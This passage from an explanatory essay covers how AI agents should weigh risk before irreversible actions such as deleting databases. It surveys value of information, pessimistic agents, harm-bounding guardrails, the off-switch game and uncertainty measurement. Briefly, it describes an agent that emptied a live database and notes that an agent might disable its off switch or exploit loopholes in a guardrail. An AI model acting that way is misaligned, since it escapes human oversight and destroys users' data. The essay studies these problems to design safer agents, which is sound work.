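Myers (1993), in *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities*, found the same pattern in simulations of a program that applied a rule 100 times and scored 1 for each success and −1 for each failure. When the chance of success was known to be 50%, scores clustered around zero. When it was equally likely to be 25% or 75% but fixed throughout the run, they clustered around −50 and +50. The average was zero in both cases, so the difference mattered only if the value of a result was not proportional to the score, for example because a bad enough run was catastrophic. Myers predicts that in some such cases an agent will prefer the safer bet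 when it is doing well and gamble when it is doing badly.

One error can also change how likely an agent should think the next one is. If one copy deletes a live database, the first agent's estimate for the next database stays at 5%, but the newcomer now knows that the labels are unreliable, and its estimate rises to 20%. At 20%, checking beats deleting unchecked by 0.70 to 0.60, even with a backup. Howard makes the same point about nuclear power plants, where one failure can significantly raise the probability that analysts should assign to a second. The other 99 copies can benefit from the first mistake only if someone tells them about it.

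Finally, the difference matters when an action can't be undone. Suppose there is no backup, a wrong deletion loses 10 points and no check is available today. The colleague who knows about the labels will be back tomorrow, and waiting a day subtracts 0.2 points. Both agents have the same average probability that deleting is safe, so both value deleting now at 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. The first agent would learn nothing by waiting, so it should delete now. The newcomer has a 75% chance of learning that it can delete safely, so waiting is worth 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55 and it should wait.

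Economists have studied this extra value of keeping an option open since the 1970s. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises the work of Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who called it quasi-option value, and of Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who compared an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option. *Metis AI* argues that ordinary expected-value calculations systematically underrate this value because they treat the decision as a one-time choice. That seems too strong. A calculation that compares only "delete now" with "never delete" does underrate it, but adding "wait until tomorrow" to the list fixes this. *Metis AI* also rejects optimisation altogether for errors that could do unbounded harm. This position is closer to the worst-case rules designed for agents that cannot trust their own list of possibilities.

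### What each cautious action costs

So far, checking has mostly been the agent's only alternative to deleting or doing nothing. The table adds other cautious actions for the case without a backup, with an invented figure for the burden of each. Each figure includes the agent's time and anyone else's. We assume the developer's answers and decisions are always correct.

| Action | Price | Expected value |
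|---|---|---|
| Inspect: compare the address with the project's settings | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Take a reversible step: make and test a backup, then delete | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| Ask: find out from the developer which database this is | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Defer: hand the decision and the deletion to the developer | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Abstain: leave the database alone | the gain from deleting | 0 |
| Delete unchecked | none | −49.05 |

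The cautious actions differ from one another by less than a point, and even the worst of them beats deleting without checking by 49 points, so choosing the wrong form of caution is a minor mistake when the stakes are this high. At low stakes, the best action depends on how many points are deducted for each form of caution.

**Inspecting** usually takes the least effort, but the agent has to be sure that it won't change anything. The July agent ran a command meant to compare schemas, and it emptied the database. In theory, free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker, who can always ignore it, but this assumes that getting the information leaves every option open.

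*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) uses 60 small time-travel puzzles to test whether agents notice when gathering information would hurt their chances. The agent may read records and then go back once to change the past, but whatever it has read stays true. In one puzzle, a dance needs a dragon head that probably never got onto the van. The agent can go back and load it, unless it has already looked at a photo that shows the head left behind. Looking at the photo first cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

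In puzzles of this kind, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 56% of runs, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28% and DeepSeek Flash in 4%. When every record carried a reminder that reading it could make some changes impossible, the first three rates fell to 1%, 6% and 3%. The models could evidently identify the danger but often didn't without a reminder. The problem may be harder in practice, because ordinary tools seldom state their side effects as clearly as these artificial puzzles do.

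**Asking** takes the user's attention, and it makes sense when the user has information that the agent cannot look up. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) subtract a fixed penalty per question from the expected improvement in the agent's final choice, and have the agent ask only if the result is positive. They compared this with the more common method of asking whenever confidence falls below a set threshold. One test mixed an animal guessing game, worth 1 point for a correct answer, with medical diagnosis, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, their method scored 14.14 and the best threshold scored 11.49. A single threshold is poorly suited to this mixture because it requires the same confidence for an animal guess as for a diagnosis.

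However, the language model supplied its own probabilities and generated the user's possible answers, so an overconfident model could still choose not to ask anything. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this problem in its benchmark by using a solver to compute how much each missing fact could change the best decision. This works for judging an agent's questions afterwards, but the agent has no such solver while it is working.

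Asking is also worth less when mistakes are easy to correct. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of asking first with the value of acting and letting the user correct any mistakes. Acting first is often better when the task is to label a button. But if the agent deletes a live database, the user can do little to correct the mistake afterward.

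**Deferring** is more burdensome because a person has to take over the decision, but that person can give permission as well as facts. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) matches the response to what is missing. If the agent lacks a required detail, it should ask for it. If it cannot confirm the state of the system, it should make one limited check and hand over to a person if that fails. If the action is a serious commitment that nobody has approved, it should describe the consequences and request approval. So an agent may have to stop for approval before deleting the database, even if it is certain that the database is live and what deleting it will do.

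They tested software that enforces such pauses across 144 scenarios and seven model families. It blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and scored 75% to 92% for usability on tasks that the user had authorised, so it also got in the way of legitimate work. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the same multiplication as before, so the software would suit an agent that handles live databases much better than one that renames files.

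**Abstaining** gives up all the gain from acting, so it makes most sense when no other cautious action is good enough. Timing also matters. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose user told them to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one. The agents cancelled first, found no suitable replacement and then reported the problem, which left the user with no flight. An agent that looked for the replacement first could have stopped with the original booking intact.

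**Taking a reversible step** requires work to make the action reversible, and more work to undo it if it turns out to be wrong. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that the agent can only compensate for, and those that nothing can repair. Renaming a database has an exact inverse, but an agent that emails the wrong customer can only apologize. Once an agent has taken an action of the third kind, a better model or prompt can't remove the need to compensate for it. To reduce that need, engineers have to change the tools or move the irreversible steps to the end of the task.

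One cautious step does not make the rest of a run cautious, either. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and made an agent try each available kind of action, then continue as usual. The agent took an irreversible action without the required authorisation in 4.3% of runs that began with a question to the user, 4.8% that began with a search, 3.4% that began with a reversible action and 3.7% that began with an irreversible one. The last group covers far fewer decision points, so the four rates are not directly comparable, but they give no sign that a single question or search made the agent's later actions safer for the user.

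### When holding back does harm

Leaving things alone is often risky, even though it is worth exactly 0 in the database example. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives an example in which an event has a 30% chance of happening. Acting when it doesn't happen means a loss of 20, and holding back when it does means a loss of 80. The expected loss is 0.70 × 20 = 14 for acting and 0.30 × 80 = 24 for holding back, so the agent should act, although acting will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

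The same can happen with a deletion. Suppose the server's disk is nearly full, and the company's site will fail tonight, a loss of 60 points, unless the agent frees some space. If there is no backup and nobody to ask, deleting the database unchecked is still worth −49.05, but leaving it alone is now worth −60, so deleting it is the better choice even though it looks reckless. If the decisive check is available, it is better than both, at 0.95 − 0.05 × 60 − 0.1 = −2.15. An agent trained to treat inaction as harmless would skip the check if the penalty for checking were slightly more than the one point it could gain by deleting, and the site would go down.

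## When the true situation is not among those considered

An expected-value calculation covers only the possibilities the agent has listed, and the July agent may have listed only two possibilities, that `migrate diff` would print the differences or that it would fail with an error. Experience often doesn't correct such a list.

### Why updating does not reveal a missing possibility

Suppose an agent thinks that either 5% or 20% of a company's database labels are wrong, and at first considers the two figures equally likely. The true figure is 10%. The agent checks 100 labels and finds 10 errors. Each error is four times as likely under the 20% figure, while each correct label is only about 1.19 times as likely under the 5% figure. But there are nine times as many correct labels as errors, so the agent now gives the 5% figure a probability of 83%. After 500 labels and 50 errors, the extra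 evidence has raised that probability to 99.97%, even though the 5% figure is false.

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the hypotheses on the list, so it can show only which of them predicts best. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the general result for independent observations from a single source. If the truth is not on the list, the probability moves to the hypotheses with the lowest relative entropy to it, which are roughly those whose predictions are least wrong.

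The agent could catch this particular mistake by checking how well the hypothesis it favours explains the evidence, as well as whether it does so better than the alternative. If only 5% of the labels were wrong, the chance of 50 or more errors in 500 labels would be under 1 in 10,000.

That test fails when the missing possibility has not yet affected what the agent has observed. Suppose another agent assigns a 75% chance to all the labels being right and a 25% chance to a fifth of them being wrong. In fact, the staff swapped the meanings of the labels in March, so every older label is right and every newer one is wrong. The agent looks up 30 older databases, finds every label correct, and now puts the chance that the next label is wrong at about 0.008%. With 1,000 points at stake and a 0.1-point penalty for checking, that is low enough for the agent to skip the check. But the next database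 is a newer one, so its label is wrong and the database is live.

This agent's favourite hypothesis fitted every observation perfectly, so no test of fit would have detected a problem. The July agent may have been in the same position if it knew only of cases where the command was used on a disposable database.

### Expecting surprises one cannot describe

An agent cannot predict which possibility it will think of next, because predicting it would mean having thought of it already. Yet agents seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, try to reconcile these two claims.

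Under their definition, an agent is aware of a possibility if it could consider that possibility in the current decision without gathering evidence or reflecting further. The July agent may therefore have been unaware that Prisma wipes shadow databases, even if the underlying model could have recited the manual's warning when asked.

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways an agent's awareness can grow. In refinement, the agent splits a possibility it had already considered. For example, it may realise that "fails with an error" could mean failing before any data changes or failing halfway through. In expansion, the agent adds a possibility incompatible with all those it had considered, such as the command succeeding and emptying the database.

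Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism doesn't specify what an agent should believe after an expansion, because it treats all learning as updating prior beliefs. Under one partial proposal, Reverse Bayesianism, the agent should preserve the ratios between its old probabilities. If it gave 90% to "prints the differences" and 10% to "fails with an error", it should still consider the first nine times as likely as the second. This rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and Roussos notes that it also faces counterexamples.

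An agent can prepare to expand its set of possibilities by adding an entry for "something I haven't thought of". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that every agent can have an entry covering all the other ways the world might be, since the agent has no grasp of that whole set. But they accept a "subjective catch-all", which stands for possibilities the agent suspects it has left out. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) defends catch-alls more broadly and argues that orthodox Bayesianism can handle growing awareness after all. A builder probably doesn't have to settle this dispute, because a subjective catch-all is enough to change a decision.

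Steele and Stefánsson illustrate this with solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policymaker might prefer it to doing nothing under every outcome anyone can name, yet reject it because there may be other outcomes. This is consistent with maximising expected value. Suppose an agent values running a command at 1 point, compared with not running it, under every outcome it can list. It also gives 1% probability to the catch-all, which covers every unlisted outcome, and expects to lose 200 points on average in that case. Running the command is then worth 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 points, so the agent should not run it.

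The 1% probability and the loss of 200 are hard to estimate. Steele and Stefánsson show how to infer something about a decision-maker's attitude to the catch-all from their preferences, but an agent needs the numbers before it can form a preference. They do suggest that novelty and complexity are reasons to expect surprises, and that past surprises can be a guide. An agent could make this more exact by keeping records. If 3 of the last 300 commands it ran for the first time had an effect it hadn't listed, 1% is a reasonable starting estimate. The possible loss is harder to estimate, but the agent's permissions limit it, since a command can't destroy data the agent's credentials don't give it access to.

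### Worst-case choice over a range of probabilities

An agent that is unsure of its probabilities can give each one a range instead of a single number, then choose the action with the highest worst-case expected value across those ranges.

Suppose the chance that a database is a test copy is between 85% and 99%. As before, deleting a test copy gains 1 point and a perfect check loses 0.1, and there is a backup, so deleting the live database loses only 1 point.

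| Chance of a test copy | Delete unchecked | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (worst case) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 95% (single estimate) | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 99% (best case) | 0.98 | 0.89 |

An agent with a single estimate of 95% deletes without checking, but one that follows the worst-case rule checks first, because 0.75 is more than 0.70.

With these numbers, the worst-case rule leads to a different choice than the single estimate only if a mistaken deletion loses between about 0.67 and 2 points. Below that range, both agents skip the check, and above it, both check. In the table, the rule saves the agent 0.05 points if the true figure is 85% but loses it 0.09 points if the true figure is 99%, so it isn't clearly an improvement at low stakes. The rule matters more when the range of possible probabilities is wide. If the chance of a test copy could be as low as 5%, checking has a worst case of −0.05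 points, and the agent leaves the database alone.

The bigger limitation is that a range of probabilities over "test" and "live" still covers only those two possibilities. It protects the agent against a bad estimate but not against an outcome the agent left out, such as the checking command itself emptying the database. The agent also has to choose the range, and if it is overconfident about its estimate, it will probably make the range too narrow.

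Engineers have applied similar rules to agents that learn from rewards. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that much of this work assumes the agent already knows approximately what every action does in every state. To learn that, the agent would have to visit the failures it is supposed to avoid.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's own agent does not need to have seen a failure to avoid it. It starts with a very large collection of world models, each of which is a complete hypothesis about how observations and rewards depend on everything that has happened so far. It gives each one a prior probability and updates these by Bayes' rule. Before each action, it ranks the models by probability and keeps the top ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the plan whose expected reward is highest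 under whichever of the remaining models is worst for that plan:

best plan = argmax over plans π of ( min over kept models ν of V(π, ν) )

where V(π, ν) is the expected future reward of plan π if model ν is true. For example, suppose the agent gives 90% to a model in which the database is a test copy, 7% to one in which it is live, and 3% to one in which the command also deletes the backups. With β at 0.95, the agent plans for the worse of the first two. With β at 0.98, it plans for the worst of all three.

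Such a pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent samples one world model and one guess about the mentor's behaviour, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also lets the mentor choose whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible reward.

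The safety guarantee concerns any event E that has never happened before, such as the loss of a live database. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time on its own initiative is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

Here w is the prior probability of a "doomed twin" of the true world, which behaves exactly like the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No evidence can distinguish the two before E happens, so if β is high enough, the twin stays among the kept models. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor, even if its designers could not have described E. Evidence was limited in the same way when 30 correct labels could not reveal the change in March, but here the limit keeps the agent away from a disaster.

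Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of calling the mentor falls towards zero.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The true world must be in the collection of models, and the mentor's actual policy must be among the agent's guesses about it. The collection must also include the doomed twin, which it does if a program could recognise E within the computing limits that define the collection. Cohen and Hutter make the first assumption plausible by allowing the collection to include every world model that a computer could approximate, but with a collection that large, nobody can carry out the calculation in general.

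The guarantee also has gaps that would matter in practice. It covers only the first occurrence of an event, so it does not apply to a second lost database. It does not prevent the mentor from causing the event. And because the proof works for any unprecedented event, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will avoid welcome ones too.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues apply a similar idea to a guardrail, a separate system that blocks an agent's proposed action if it is too likely to cause harm. The guardrail considers many theories of the world, each with a probability given the evidence and its own estimate of the chance of harm. They assume that one of the theories is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the estimates could hide a high estimate from the correct theory, so a cautious guardrail uses the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

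Suppose that in July a guardrail had held three theories about the command:

| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| It only compares schemas | 90% | 0.1% |
| It may leave stray tables behind | 8% | 1% |
| It empties the database at the given address | 2% | 100% |

The average chance of harm is about 2.2%, so a guardrail that blocked actions above 5% would let the command through. A cautious guardrail would instead multiply each theory's probability by its chance of harm, pick the theory with the largest product, and use that theory's estimate. The third theory has the largest product and an estimate of 100%, so the cautious guardrail would block the command.

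Bengio and colleagues prove that if observations are independent draws from the same source, then after enough observations this estimate is never below the true chance of harm. They do not say how many observations that takes.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because each action affects what it sees next. For this case they prove a different bound. A theory counts as plausible if it holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following is then true at all times:

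true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any plausible theory

provided that α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If that prior was 10% and the builder accepts a 5% risk that the bound fails, α must be below 0.5%. The third theory's share is 2%, so it counts as plausible and the guardrail blocks the command. With α at 5%, the guardrail would ignore that theory and put the chance of harm at no more than 1%.

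If nobody had thought of the third theory, the guardrail's estimate would be at most 1%, however small α was. The guarantee requires the true theory to have a nonzero prior probability, so it covers a true theory with a low prior but not one that was left out.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, and a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. With α close to zero, the guardrail based on the second bound rejected almost everything, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. Because the truth was one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities, a guarantee at the 95% level would need α below about 0.00005, which is in the range where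 the guardrail stopped the agent from doing much.

When α was large, the guardrail's estimate was at or above the true chance of harm more often than the theory guaranteed, but mostly for the safer actions. It usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

### Uncertainty about the goal

The possibilities an agent considers may also leave out what its user wants. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study an agent that knows it is uncertain about this. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the agent off. The agent tries to maximise U, the action's value to that person, but only the person knows U.

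If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The agent's incentive to wait is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the developer wants a table deleted, which would be worth 1 point, and deleting it against the developer's wishes would lose 1,000. Waiting is worth 0.95 and switching off is worth 0, so the incentive is 0.95. If the loss is only 1 point, acting at once is worth 0.90 and the incentive falls to 0.05. These are the same numbers as for perfect information about whether a database is live, because the person's decision serves as free information about U.

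The agent's incentive to wait for approval shrinks as it becomes more certain, and the person's mistakes can outweigh it. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that the deletion is wanted, a wanted deletion gains 1 point, an unwanted one loses 1 point, and the developer wrongly refuses 1% of the deletions they would benefit from. Acting at once is worth 0.998 points on average and waiting is worth 0.989, so the agent acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

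Critics object that this kind of deference is temporary, because an agent has no more reason to defer once it thinks it has learned what the person wants. The online encyclopedia Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information, and an agent with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

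Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that even an agent that shares the person's interests may do better if it sometimes acts without waiting. In one of their games, the person knows which version of an operating system is running, and the agent knows which version its file-deletion code was written for. Old-version code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. New-version code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, because it crashes the old system. All four combinations are equally likely, and the person and agent cannot share what they know. If the agent always waits, the best average result is 1. If it runs old-version code at once and waits only with new-version code, the average is 1.75.

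An agent that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or the agent less, can make the agent defer less often, so neither change reliably encourages deference.

In these games, the person benefits when the agent skips the wait, because the agent's beliefs are sound. The objection is more serious when the agent's list of possible wishes is incomplete. Suppose a developer wants to keep an old blog table, but the agent assumes the developer wants either a tidier schema or a faster one, and both would justify dropping the table. As the agent watches the developer work, it becomes nearly certain which of the two the developer wants and stops asking.

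Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to represent the agent's uncertainty accurately, and show that exaggerating it makes the agent less useful. The advice is sensible but doesn't help an agent that cannot tell what it has left out. Designers could instead reserve a fixed probability, say 1%, for wishes that are not on the list, and never let evidence reduce it. If an unwanted deletion would lose 1,000 points, the incentive to wait stays at 0.99 however much the agent learns. If it would lose 1 point, the incentive is only 0.01, so the agent can stop asking about trivial matters. Designers could also require permission for certain actions, however confident the agent is.

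### Growing wiser first

Some people who work on AI safety propose that AI systems should become wiser before they do anything irreversible in an unfamiliar domain. A coding agent can easily follow a modest version of this by reading the manual and trying an irreversible command on a throwaway copy first. Either step might reveal the possibility it had missed.

The proposal is harder to apply to judgments that cannot be tested. An agent can find out by experiment whether a command empties a database, but not how much weight to give future generations. If its standards for such questions are poor, further reflection by those standards may only make it more confident. It also has to decide when it has become wise enough, which raises the same problem as deciding when it has learned enough to stop deferring.

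*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* raises a different objection, that wise judgments are often intuitive and intuitions are hard to explain, even to oneself. The reasons that people or AI systems give afterwards may not be the real ones, so a person would have difficulty checking those reasons. One reply is to give intuitions against acting more weight than intuitions in favor of it. If an agent has a bad feeling about a command, that may be a good enough reason to pause and ask, even if it can't explain the feeling, but an unexplained feeling that the command is safe should not be enough to run it on a live database.

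### Paralysis, priors and computation

The most common objection to pessimism is that it leads to paralysis, since someone with enough imagination can connect any action to a disaster. The results from the explosion game support this objection, as does a 2003 study by Gaskett, cited by Cohen and Hutter, which found that extreme worst-case reasoning did more harm than good. Cohen and Hutter respond by making the degree of pessimism adjustable and providing a mentor the agent can turn to when it has no acceptable plan. This works only if the mentor is available. If the disk is filling up tonight and nobody is answering, the agent has to compare the worst case of deleting with the worst case of waiting, and cannot assume that waiting is safe.

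A second objection is that the guarantees depend on prior probabilities that nobody knows how to choose. In Cohen and Hutter's bound, if the doomed twin has a prior of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. They reply that the agent can begin with a long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions, which would raise the probability of the true world. But that would raise the twin's probability by the same factor, leaving the ratio between the two as the prior set it. A builder who gives too little weight to a certain kind of disaster therefore can't rely on safe experience to correct the mistake.

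The exact calculation also requires a lot of computation, and its guarantees do not automatically apply to an approximation. Cohen and Hutter's agent is tractable only with very simple collections of models, though they hope that approximations will preserve its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the probabilities quickly, but acknowledge that its errors could be dangerous, particularly if the agent proposing actions learns to find loopholes in the estimates.

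### What carries over to language models

The theorems do not apply to a language model, because it has no explicit collection of world models with probabilities attached. There is therefore nothing to rank, and nobody can confirm that the truth has a positive prior. A builder can ask the model to list several things a command might do and give each a probability, but these numbers are only the model's estimates and need not follow Bayes' rule. Asking the same model 20 times is of limited help, because a possibility that the model tends to overlook could be missing from all 20 answers.

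Some of the reasoning is still useful without the guarantees. An agent can judge a command by the worst plausible account of the situation instead of the most likely one, and hand the decision to a person when every option looks disastrous under some plausible account. A separate model can do the judging, preferably one trained differently so that it is less likely to have the same blind spots. The agent can also search its logs for earlier uses of the command in the project, and take extra care if it finds none.

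A language model also has an advantage over the idealised agents in these theorems, which must have every hypothesis from the start. It can form new hypotheses by drawing on training data it had not yet used in the decision. If the July agent had considered what `migrate diff` could destroy, it might have recalled the warning about shadow databases. Failing that, it might at least have opened the manual.

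## Measuring how uncertain an agent is

The rules for when to check or ask all start from a probability, such as a 95% chance that a database is a test copy. A language model doesn't store that number anywhere a builder could read it, so builders have to estimate it, mostly from one of four signals.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's output probabilities | Almost none |
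| Stated confidence | Text output only | A line of text |
| Disagreement among samples | Text output only | One more run per sample |
| Probe on activations | The model's internal states | Almost none in use, but training needs many runs with known outcomes |

Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group the estimates by confidence level, find the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more estimates.

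### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it picked gives the probability of the whole text. That product shrinks as the text gets longer, whatever its quality, so researchers often use the average log-probability per token instead.

If the probabilities are too high, temperature scaling can lower them. The builder divides the raw scores behind the probabilities by a constant, called the temperature, chosen to best fit a set of examples with known answers. With two options and a temperature of 2, 95% becomes 81% and 99% becomes 91%. The order of the probabilities stays the same, so scaling can improve calibration but not discrimination. The examples have to resemble what the agent will face, and Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn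 in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the later steps of a run may look quite different from the earlier ones.

The larger problem is that these probabilities measure uncertainty about wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but split the probability between them, as do two commands with the same effect. A model can also be nearly certain of what to write when it is wrong about the facts. Once the July agent had typed the name of the shadow-database field, it may have had little doubt about which address to put there, but that wouldn't show whether it knew what Prisma would do with the address.

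Many builders can't use output probabilities to measure an agent's uncertainty. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most frontier models do not consistently provide these probabilities.

### Stated confidence

A builder can ask any model that produces text how confident it is, but has to decide what the confidence should refer to. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent writes a number from 0 to 100 beside each action, and the number should match the chance that the whole task will succeed. The reason given for rating the whole task is that several actions may be acceptable at any step, so "the correct step" has no clear meaning. This number is useful for deciding when to abandon a run. Before a destructive command, the agent needs a different number, the chance that the command will do damage.

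*Blind Spots* (2026) describes a way to measure a model's confidence before it starts a terminal task. The model sees only the task instruction and gives five separate estimates of its chance of success, which are then averaged. Averaging reduces noise in the estimates, but if the model is generally too optimistic, the average will be too.

Lin and colleagues review several reasons to distrust the confidence a model states as a number. Models tend to give high, round figures, the wording of the question changes the figure, and training on human preferences can make overconfidence worse. The model also generates the number as text, just as it generates its written reasoning. Either may not reflect what drove the answer, and the model may adjust the number to what the user seems to want to hear.

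### Disagreement among samples

Another method is to ask a model the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Suppose a builder asks ten times what kind of database an address belongs to. The model answers "test" three times, "the test copy" three times, "a test database" twice and "the live one" twice. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. It is 0 bits when they are all the same and 1 bit when they split evenly between two options. If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy here is 1.97 bits. If answers with the same meaning count as one, the split is eight to two and the entropy is 0.72 bits. This second figure, called semantic entropy, is the one that matters for deciding what to do.

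Grouping actions by meaning is harder than grouping sentences. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same result, while two identical calls may have different results because something changed in between. Sampling also takes a lot of computation over a long task. An agent can draft its next command many times, but it cannot repeat an irreversible action, such as deleting a live database, to see whether the outcomes agree.

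Agreement doesn't show that the answer is right, either, because all ten samples can share the model's blind spots.

### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

The standard way to separate a lack of knowledge from chance is to compare several predictors:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

Suppose one predictor gives a 90% chance that an address is live and another gives 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement between the predictors. If both predictors give 50%, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each prediction, and the disagreement is zero.

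In theory, the predictors are all the versions of a model that are plausible given the training data. The disagreement part then measures epistemic uncertainty, and the average part measures aleatoric uncertainty. But a deployed model is a single version, so its disagreement part is always zero. Lin and colleagues point out that the formula then attributes all the model's uncertainty to chance, even when it comes from a lack of knowledge.

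Repeated sampling does not solve this. If a model gives each of two options a 50% probability, ten samples will split roughly five to five, but they all come from one predictor, so the split counts toward the average part of the formula. Researchers approximate disagreement between models by fine-tuning several variants of one model, which helps only to the extent that the variants make different mistakes.

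Even with good predictors, the formula can't determine whether an agent should investigate. Its disagreement part estimates how much the predictors would learn from more training data, not how much the agent could learn by looking. If two predictors both give a probability of 50%, their disagreement is zero, yet the agent could settle the question in seconds by reading the project's settings.

### Probes on internal activations

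A probe is a small classifier that predicts success or failure from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Probes are the most direct way to look for a danger that is represented in an agent's activations but missing from its output.

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested this on three small open-weight models that worked in a terminal, a database or a Python interpreter. One of their probes averages the activations from the end of each action across the run, compresses the average to 64 numbers, and predicts from those whether the run succeeded. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the nine combinations of model and task, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for recalibrated token probabilities. Another method, which used only observable information from the run, including how output probabilities changed, scored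 0.58 to 0.80. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using information from the whole run, and less from using the model's activations.

Mammen and colleagues present their probes as a monitor for live agents, but the scores above use activations from complete runs. A monitor meant to prevent a deletion has to work before the command executes. Mammen and colleagues also trained and tested each probe on the same kind of task, and Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can predict the success of an agent's actions. A probe shows only that the activations contain some information about success. Causal tests are needed to determine whether the agent uses that information.

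### Why a whole task is harder than one answer

Most of these methods come from research on single questions, where a model gives one answer and a researcher marks it right or wrong. But an agent's task has many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time.

Errors in a run are rarely independent, though. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time. An agent that gives each step a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated on the steps, and multiplying them gives a 25% chance of completing the task. But if a single coin toss decides both steps, the true chance is 50% when both succeed on heads, and zero when one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. The agent's confidence in each step is 50% in all these cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

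Uncertainty can also fall during a task. Oh and colleagues describe a flight-booking agent that starts without knowing the traveller's dates or budget and finds out by asking. A method that sums or averages uncertainty over the whole run still counts this early uncertainty against the agent. When they tested such an average on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, it did not reliably separate failed runs from successful ones. On telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply near the end of the failed runs.

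What the agent observes may also be wrong. Its token probabilities are a poor guide to this, since an outdated settings file can still be easy to predict. Oh and colleagues also compared the probability the agent assigned to the simulated customer's messages with the probability assigned by the model that wrote them, and found large differences.

The request may also be ambiguous, and most methods for single answers don't account for this because they take the question as given. If a developer asks an agent to delete "the old tables", the agent can be confident about every command and still delete the wrong tables. Conversely, an agent may be very uncertain whether to read the settings or list the tables next, but this uncertainty is harmless because both actions are sensible.

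Oh and colleagues tested two token-probability measures and stated confidence on GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. The AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, and many were close to chance. Better methods will be hard to develop without better data, and only four of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed evaluate every turn.

### Confidence over the course of a run

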